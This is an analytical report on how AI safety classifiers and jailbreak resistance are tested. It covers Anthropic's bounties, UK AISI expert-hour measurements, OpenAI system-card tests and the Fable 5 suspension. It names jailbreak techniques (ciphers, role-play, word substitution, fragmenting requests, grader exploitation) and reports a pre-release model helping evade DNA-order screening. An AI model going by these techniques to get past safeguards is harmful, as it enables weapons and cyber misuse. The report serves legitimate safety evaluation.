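In summer 2024, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered selected people early access to an unreleased safeguard and up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. About 800 people applied through HackerOne. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, graded the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three.

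The researchers estimated how long participants worked from usage logs, since nobody had timed them. They divided the logs into slots of equal length, counted the slots in which each person sent a query, and chose the slot length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 per active person. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is therefore cautious, although people may have overstated their hours in the survey.

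The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype with two classifiers, one checking the user's input and the other checking the model's output as it was generated. Participants knew about this design. They received ten forbidden questions and could use any technique. The researchers had a model without safety training answer each question, then listed the key points in its answers. An AI grader counted how many of those points each participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average of the model without safety training, and a universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. For most of the program, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and resubmit once.

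The participants sent in 113 reports, and the researchers kept 85 after removing irrelevant and superseded ones. No report passed for all ten questions, but nine passed for more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed for more than five. Only four reports passed for the hardest question, while more than 30 passed for the easiest.

Even these scores probably overstate how much the attackers got. The best reports mostly exploited the grader, either by replacing dangerous terms with vaguer ones until the question was almost harmless, or by producing very long answers that mentioned many of the key points in passing. The researchers read such answers and found that many would have been much less useful than the unprotected model's.

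One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier detected harm. The researchers did not count the report because the classifier itself had worked. Excluding the report is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Blocking that much leaves attackers far fewer gaps to find, and no company could sell an assistant that refused so often. The bounty therefore showed that classifiers could resist skilled people for a long time, but not that a usable version could.

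Anthropic later built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a statistically insignificant difference, and added 23.7% to computing costs. Bounty participants never attacked this version. Anthropic instead tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

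### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content, apparently the more practical version of its classifiers. The challenge had eight questions, arranged as levels, and an automated grader told people whether they had passed. Anthropic's web post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that 13,960 people spent a total of more than 10,000 hours on it. The post's main results cover only the 339 people who passed at least one level, who together spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats.

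Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another's technique borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last one only after the attacker supplied parts of the answer. The other two had detailed answers to every question but no universal jailbreak. The successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for suspicious words, all of which Inie's interviewees had used two years earlier.

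Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader gave immediate feedback, whereas a real attacker would have to test an answer by following its instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found. Both points are fair, but real attackers can take longer than a week and may need an answer to only one question.

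Anthropic later wrote that its bug bounty had produced one universal jailbreak, but that jailbreak came from the public challenge. The 2024 bounty, which tested a much stricter prototype, produced none.

### The system of January 2026

Further testing exposed a weakness in having separate classifiers for input and output. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and have the model put them together, or have the model disguise its answer, as in the "food flavourings" example. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the next generation, describes replacing the pair with a single classifier for the whole exchange. This classifier needed 50% more compute, so Anthropic put a lightweight detector in front of it.

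The detector is a linear probe. At each token, it multiplies the guarded model's activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, the probe's score is an average over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word is not enough to flag a whole conversation as harmful.

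If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to the computation required.

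Bounty hunters attacked this system and three earlier designs. The main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half as much detail as the unprotected model gave.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Refusals in real traffic | Running cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
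| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is the lowest rate of the four designs, but the counts are small. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been as vulnerable as the design with two classifiers in sequence, they would have found one or none almost half the time. Attackers found about 8 vulnerabilities per million queries in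 the three newer designs combined, compared with 19 in the oldest. This combined rate is better evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps, but the bounties also differed in their questions and rewards, and the designs guarded different models.

The savings in compute are much clearer than the gain in security. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the early 2025 version to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the 0.05% is not strictly a false positive rate.

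### What "none found" can support

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that each discovery is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is

r ≤ 3/T.

Testers who find no jailbreaks in 3,000 hours therefore cannot rule out a rate of one per 1,000 hours. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test alone can't show that. When testers find one jailbreak, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 4.7/T on the rate.

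| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bounty, strict prototype | 4,720 | 0 | 1 per 1,580 hours |
| Public challenge, people who passed a level | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
| Bounty on the January 2026 system | 1,736 | 0 | 1 per 580 hours |

The newest system has the weakest bound only because people spent the least time attacking it. The table gives little reason to think the 2024 prototype was more secure than the version in the public challenge. If people had found universal jailbreaks in the prototype at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have had a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The prototype's high refusal rate is a better reason to think it was more secure.

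The formula treats every hour of work as equally productive. If some people are much more skilled than others, the bound applies only to the average over all hours worked. Suppose people capable of finding a universal jailbreak did 5% of the work in a 3,000-hour test. They would have contributed only 150 hours, so their rate could be as high as one success per 50 hours.

Bounty hunters made 569,000 queries against the design with two classifiers in sequence, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all the target questions. A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* says that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, from Anthropic, reports that government testers found more sophisticated weaknesses when they had deeper access, including to unprotected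 versions of the models.

Automated systems can outperform people at finding jailbreaks. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), people spent 430 hours on a biology bounty and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions. Anthropic's automated system, Anvil, reportedly beat the human results in 23 of 24 biology tests and tied in the other.

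Counting people instead of hours can also help. If none of 183 people succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the share of such people who would succeed is 1.6%. That share of the 13,960 people who tried the public challenge would be about 230. Anthropic had selected the 183 partly for skill, so the share among the public is probably lower, but even a tenth of 1.6% would mean about 23 successful attackers.

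Testers who exchange ideas do not search independently. If two thirds of 3,000 hours went into repeating attacks others had already tried, the test would count as only 1,000 independent hours, and the upper bound on the success rate would rise to one per 333 hours. But testers can also build on each other's partial successes, so the rate may increase during a test. A test with no successes would then limit the average rate so far but be weak evidence about the next hour.

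The rate seems to have increased during the public challenge. All four successful entrants finished in the last two days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Sharing need not have been the cause, since the levels took time to work through, people learned from their own attempts, and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. If the challenge had lasted only five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had passed all eight levels.

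A success rate that is low in testing can still be too high for a popular product, which more people will attack. At one success per 1,000 hours, 10,000 hours of attacks would produce ten universal jailbreaks on average, and if a finder posts even one online, others can use it. A system would need a rate below about one per 195,000 hours to have a 95% chance of withstanding 10,000 hours of attacks. To demonstrate such a rate by the same method, testers would have to work for roughly 580,000 hours without succeeding.

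No bounty will ever be large enough for human testing to prove that a widely used safeguard will hold. Testing can show that an attack takes a skilled person days instead of minutes, and that delay gives the company time to notice repeated refusals, ban accounts and patch weaknesses. For this reason, Anthropic recommends using other defences alongside the classifiers.

The bound also applies only to a system that is switched on and correctly installed. The extra 128 tokens in the first bounty came from a bug in the software around the classifiers, and Anthropic found in later tests that such bugs can work as jailbreaks. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a simpler failure, in which the filters were off for 11 months. The bounties could not have revealed this, because participants were given a version with the classifiers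 on.

### Objections to the design of the bounties

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal of the first bounty. He thought a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The rules did reward partial success, because payments rose with the number of questions answered. But the announcement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak left out the nine reports that passed on more than six questions.

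Anthropic argues that making a weapon requires many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. The researchers used the 60% figure in a similar model because their most successful participant had answered six of the ten questions in full. They called the model illustrative, and its assumptions favour the defence because an attacker can try another jailbreak after a failure and may already know how to do most of the steps. A narrow jailbreak could be enough for somebody stuck on one step.

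The result also depends on the choice of questions. In the first bounty, few reports succeeded on the hardest question and many on the easiest, so a different set of ten could have produced a noticeably better or worse result for the same classifiers. The researchers recommended choosing questions that an actual attacker would need to answer. For the later tests, they replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones for practice, along with the grading criteria. The scope has also narrowed. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which accepts reports at any time, covers only biological threats, so its results provide no evidence about malware or fraud.

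Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the first bounty, including almost $3,000 for completing surveys. That is an average of about $20 per estimated hour, but Anthropic paid mainly for successful reports, so a person could work for days and earn almost nothing. An answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail of the unprotected model's answer. Participants had little reason to improve it beyond that, so stronger attacks may have gone undiscovered.

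Anthropic has since raised the maximum reward, to $25,000 in May 2025 and later to $35,000. The May program, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), invited people to attack unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants now get free access to the model, and each answer with at least 75% of the unprotected model's detail increases the reward by 5%. The company also raised payments for universal jailbreaks and cut them for narrower ones. This encourages people to look for the most dangerous attacks, but gives them less reason to find and report the partial successes that worried Willison.

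The public challenge is more open to the objection that a company was using unpaid labour. It began without prizes, and Anthropic said it would use the data to strengthen the classifiers before putting them into its products. On February 5 it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000, including awards to two other successful entrants who had not qualified for either prize. That is at most $5.50 for each hour participants spent, and thousands of them received nothing. But taking part was voluntary, and many people spent only a few minutes on it, with an average of about 45 minutes. The objection is stronger for the 339 people who passed at least one level, since they spent about 11 hours each on average and only four entries won money.

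Members of the standing program face stricter terms. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after the company has fixed it. These restrictions prevent outsiders from checking how the company graded a report or whether a patch worked. Anthropic alone decides which reports deserve payment, and it can use the data indefinitely.

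People outside the program can report universal jailbreaks found on public platforms, but the process depends on the company responding. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported in December a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic had not answered emails about a jailbreak that still worked. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if it is true, a higher maximum reward would not have fixed the problem.

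## The UK AI Security Institute's count of expert hours

When testers find no universal jailbreak, as in most of Anthropic's bounties, the hours they spent give only an upper limit on how often people succeed. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation founded in 2023, have found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they have tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, can therefore compare safeguards more directly, by how long an expert needed to defeat them.

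### What the experts have to achieve

The institute's red teamers work with developers, pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the developers' policies. The institute records how long an expert works before one technique meets the standard for a universal jailbreak, whether the expert invents the technique or finds and applies an existing one.

The AI Security Institute says its universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. But for its best-known comparison, it instead reports compliance, meaning how often the model goes along with harmful requests. It warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

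Anthropic's first bounty had a stricter test of universality, because one jailbreak had to work on all ten questions. One of the institute's jailbreaks worked on 89% of requests. If each request were independent, a jailbreak with that success rate would work on all ten only 31% of the time. This may partly explain why government experts succeed within hours when bounty hunters worked for thousands of hours without success. The experts are also specialists, they attacked different systems, and Anthropic has given government testers deeper access than ordinary participants get.

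### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute compared two leading models from 2024 and 2025, which it calls Model A and Model B. Model B came out six months after Model A. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak Model A, using a weakness that was already public, and the jailbreak worked 98% of the time. Jailbreaking Model B took more than seven hours and required a new, complex attack, which worked 89% of the time. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which the institute rounds to 40.

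The AI Security Institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection at several companies. It mentions newer safety training from OpenAI, classifiers such as Anthropic's, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. It does not name the two models, so outsiders can't work out how much each measure contributed.

Part of the gap arises because the expert used a weakness in Model A that somebody else had already discovered, but had to devise the attack on Model B. The ten minutes for Model A exclude the time spent on that discovery. A developer could produce some of this gap just by patching every published jailbreak, without making new attacks any harder to invent. If the expert had also needed a new attack for Model A, the ratio would probably have been well below 40.

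The unequal success rates distort the ratio in the opposite direction. The attack on Model B failed on 11% of requests and the attack on Model A failed on 2%, so reaching 98% on Model B would have taken even longer, if the expert could have done it at all.

The absolute times matter more than the ratio in deciding how far to trust a safeguard. Seven hours is about one working day. Someone who gives up after a few refusals won't spend that long, but a group with one skilled and determined member easily could. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but it did not measure this, and some novices may never succeed. In the HackerOne contest, only one of the players who had solved fewer than ten challenges solved the hardest.

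### Where protection is uneven

The institute also published comparisons between developers, between kinds of request, and between open and closed models. These use the stricter standard, which requires the extracted information to be nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Models A and B, six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
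| Recent models from two developers, biological requests | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The same model resisted biological requests for five hours but other harmful requests for only ten minutes. This 30-fold difference is almost as large as the gap between Models A and B. One explanation is that a classifier trained to recognise dangerous biology doesn't block requests about fraud or malware. Another is that some kinds of harmful request resemble few legitimate ones, so a developer can block them strictly without inconveniencing many legitimate users. Safeguard coverage was uneven even within a single category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

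Developers' defences seem to differ mainly because of how much work each developer has put into them and which of its products get the best ones. The AI Security Institute found that basic jailbreaks anyone could look up worked on some very recent systems. The claim that "safeguards have improved 40-fold" is therefore true only of one pair of models on one subject, and another company's customers may have seen no improvement.

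Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any classifier that comes with it, and the developer can't recall the copies to patch them. The institute mentions early evidence that removing certain material from the training data can keep a model from learning harmful skills, but says it is unclear how well this works in practice.

The institute found that models' capability was only weakly related to their resistance to attacks in the spring 2025 contest it had run with Gray Swan. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Many of the contest's attacks were prompt injections, so this is weaker evidence about jailbreaks. There is still reason to expect the same pattern with jailbreaks, because a more capable model may be able to process languages or codes that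 its monitoring system cannot.

### Effort as a yardstick

Time to first success has some advantages over an attack success rate. It describes an attacker who reads replies and adapts, it doesn't depend on a fixed list of prompts, and a minister or company director can understand it immediately. But it is very noisy when each model has only one recorded time.

Suppose that an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work, as in the calculation for Anthropic's bounties. Let T₁ and T₂ be the times needed for two models that are in fact equally hard. The chance that the second takes at least x times as long as the first is

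P(T₂ ≥ xT₁) = 1/(1 + x).

For x = 42 this is 2.3%, so the difference between Models A and B is unlikely to be pure luck. The same reasoning gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 1,600 for the true ratio. Real search times probably vary less than this calculation assumes, because experts learn as they go and some steps simply take time, and that would narrow the interval. The need for a new kind of attack is also evidence that Model B was harder. But a single pair of times cannot distinguish a 40-fold improvement from a fourfold one.

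The institute also picked this pair as an illustration. Ten equally hard models would form 45 pairs, and in about one of those the later model would take at least 42 times as long by chance. The AI Security Institute says that it wants to show broad trends, not rank particular models or developers, and that nobody should read its results as a forecast. Two models are too few to show a trend, and we can't tell from one pair of dates whether the next release will take three hours or 300.

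Experts also bring experience, prompts, scripts and attack programs from earlier jobs to each new model. If the time needed to break a model falls, the experts may have improved while the safeguards stayed the same. When the time rises, as it did between Models A and B, the safeguards may have improved more than the increase suggests. Testers could separate the two effects by keeping an old system unchanged and attacking it again with each new set of tools. They would also need a rule for counting automated work, because a program can keep searching when the expert isn't working.

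Most of the differences between official testers' circumstances and a customer's shorten the time testers need to find a jailbreak. Testers may know how the safeguards work, and they can presumably collect hundreds of refusals without losing their accounts. Real attackers, however, are more numerous. If one expert needs seven hours on average, 42 equally skilled people searching independently will find the first jailbreak in an average of ten minutes. Their combined hours of work are the same, but the developer has much less time to react.

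Only the first person to find a technique has to spend the full time discovering it. If the expert who spent seven hours on Model B had posted the technique, the next attacker might have needed ten minutes, as the expert did with Model A. Defenders therefore also need to know how long a technique keeps working once others have it. The shared prompts that Shen and colleagues tracked in 2023 often kept working for months. A developer that monitors its traffic and patches quickly could cut this to days, but the time to first success would not change. That time also doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do, so severity needs a separate score.

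The institute argues that safeguards are useful even if they can be broken, because they delay the point at which misuse becomes easy. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so an ability that only the best-defended models have today will eventually be available from a developer that doesn't use safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by using the same abilities for defence. On this view, seven hours of expert work matter more as a sign of how many other people the safeguard will stop than as a barrier to experts.

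### The institute's test of GPT-5.5

In 2026, the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It extracted forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent, using software tools to carry out a series of steps.

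That is a worse result for the developer than the 89% on Model B, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI chose the requests and the subject was cyberattacks, where harmless and harmful work look much more alike than they do in biology. Security staff legitimately ask how to find and exploit flaws in their own systems, so a safeguard strict enough to stop every attacker would also block many of these staff.

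### Two jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. According to OpenAI, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Jailbreaking such a model could do far more damage than jailbreaking a 2023 chatbot.

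OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a static test and a multi-turn test. Both are run on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the product, so they measure the effect of safety training alone. The UK institute instead measures how long a whole system withstands attack.

The static test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks. AI attackers, including GPT-Red, were instructed to jailbreak GPT models and wrote the prompts. The score is the share of prompts on which the model refuses to give unsafe help. Half of the prompts in each subject came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data. This helps show whether Astra has learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the style of the attackers it trained against.

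OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The share of requests that got past the model therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

The multi-turn test comes closer to what people do. Its attackers, which grew out of OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises, probe the model, read the answers and change their strategy over several turns. Grading depends on whether the answers could meaningfully help someone cause harm. OpenAI reports results by attacker budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the pass rate falls as the budget grows. A curve of pass rates is much more informative than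 one success rate, because readers can look up the result for the number of attempts they are worried about. This is the closest measure in the system cards to the institute's count of hours, though it uses a program's attempts instead of an expert's working time.

Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on this test too. OpenAI takes this as promising evidence that the resistance generalises, since the attackers were new to Astra and quite different from those in its training. 鲍's article on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports that the smaller models that followed, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested. These results don't establish how long a skilled person would need, because AI attackers may miss approaches that a person would think of, and a person would also have to get past the classifiers.

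### What a fixed set of old prompts can measure

A fixed set of prompts takes few resources to run and tests every model on the same prompts. It works well for catching regressions, where a new version of a model fails at something the old version did correctly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checked Astra this way, using jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and then ran new automated attacks.

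Such a set is much less suited to measuring how far a new model has improved on an old one. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on a random 10% of all possible jailbreaks. A tester collects prompts that beat the older model and tries them on the newer one. The older model refuses none of them, by construction, and the newer one refuses 90%, although it is no better. OpenAI's static set has a milder form of this problem. Its attackers targeted earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for that reason. Including an attacker unknown to the training process doesn't remove the bias, because that attacker's prompts also predate the new model.

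If the cyber prompts were chosen in a similar way, this makes the rise from 59% to 91.5% hard to interpret. Some of the rise is probably real, since Astra also did better against attackers that could adapt. OpenAI could find out how much by generating a second set of prompts aimed at Astra, with the same effort, and running both sets on both models.

Old prompts also become less useful for comparing models. OpenAI dropped two earlier prompt injection tests because its recent models had nearly perfect scores. Astra scores 99.99% on another test, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI calls that test saturated too. But Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, so a high score may mostly reflect which attacks a test includes.

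A fixed set of prompts stays the same after a refusal, while a person looks for whatever caused the refusal and changes it. Shen and colleagues saw how much such changes matter when GPT-3.5 accepted prompts it had learned to reject once they contained random typing errors. The institute's comparison of two anonymous models is another example. A collection of published jailbreaks would have shown immediately that Model A was vulnerable. It would probably have given Model B an excellent score, even though an expert broke Model B in about a day's work.

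### The fall in resistance in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the card's acknowledgement that OpenAI had observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and had then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

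A refusal boundary is the line between what a model will and will not help with. If developers move it so that the model refuses more high-risk requests, some jailbreaks can fail because a disguised request has to look more innocent to get through. This change does not necessarily make the model better at recognising disguises, and the model may also wrongly refuse more requests from people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as virologists and security researchers.

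GPT-6 Astra had been OpenAI's most robust model, but its more capable successor was initially easier to jailbreak. This setback shows why two results aren't enough to establish a trend. Resistance depends on training that the developer has to repeat and check for every release, which fits the institute's finding that resistance doesn't come automatically with capability.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, describes a related problem in more detail. SecureBio received early access on October 26. In one test, it asks an AI agent to get around the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, the first version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models in the same condition had refused all of them.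 In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which reduces the immediate danger but could still teach a method that works on harmful sequences.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. A week later it received updated versions, and the one without classifiers refused every request. Throughout testing, the classifiers had blocked every request to the versions with full production safeguards, so a customer would never have seen the weakness that testers with special access found. SecureBio argues that the weakness still mattered because an attacker might jailbreak the classifiers and OpenAI may disable them for trusted users.

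This test measures refusals of harmful requests, not resistance to jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how large the regression in the system card was or whether it had the same cause as the problem SecureBio found. SecureBio also used the same benchmark to find the problem and to check the fix, so the second score of 100% could mean that OpenAI had restored the model's general caution about biology, or only that the model had learned to refuse this particular kind of task. Testing the model with requests on a related subject that OpenAI had not seen would help to distinguish these explanations.

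## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the scoring of jailbreak severity

In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic had to shut the model off for every customer. The company and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no accepted standard for judging severity. Anthropic has since drafted one with other companies.

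### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. Anthropic released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, but only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to prevent people from misusing the same abilities.

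In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards. Testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself attacked them for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak. SecurityBrief Asia reported that participants in an external bug bounty also found none after more than 1,000 hours. As in Anthropic's earlier bounties, finding none sets only an upper limit on how often people would find a universal jailbreak, and does not measure how often they would find narrow ones.

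Anthropic released both models on June 9. Dianne Na Penn, one of its product managers, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails. When the classifiers blocked a request about a high-risk subject such as cybersecurity or biology, the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a change it knew customers would dislike.

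Within days Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists look-alike characters and fictional framing among the alleged methods. Anthropic disputed the claim. It wrote on June 12 that the potential jailbreaks it had heard about produced either harmless answers or minor findings that gave no help specific to a Mythos-class model.

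Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, June 11, according to media reports summarised by Fortune (2026). It was unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests. The Decoder reports that executives from other technology companies also warned officials, and that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily.

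In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on June 12, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because of a "deemed export" standard, under which the government treats giving a foreign national access to the model as equivalent to exporting it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised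 developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

### The government's reasons

The letter cited national security but did not explain the specific concern, according to Anthropic, so the reasons are known mostly from press reports. Fortune lists Jassy's warning, fears about cyberattacks and concern that people in China were getting unauthorised access. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal account in which Jassy met White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards.

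*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) also reports that an administration official told Axios the government did not view other models as national security threats. That helps to explain why officials might have worried about an apparently modest jailbreak. Anthropic itself described the underlying model as exceptionally good at hacking, and the safeguards separated the public version from the restricted one. Three days after launch, a major technology company had shown that people could get past some of those safeguards. Officials couldn't yet know how much further the technique would go, and a suspension, unlike an attack, could be reversed later.

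The order fits the concern about China better than the concern about the jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have left every American free to use the technique. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had fewer safeguards and so needed no jailbreak to do much of this work. Both facts make more sense if officials were worried about foreign access to the model's abilities in general and the Amazon report made that worry urgent.

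Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits a licence, although no law required one for the launch.

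### How much the Amazon jailbreak revealed

Anthropic's main defence was that attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and found that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. All eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

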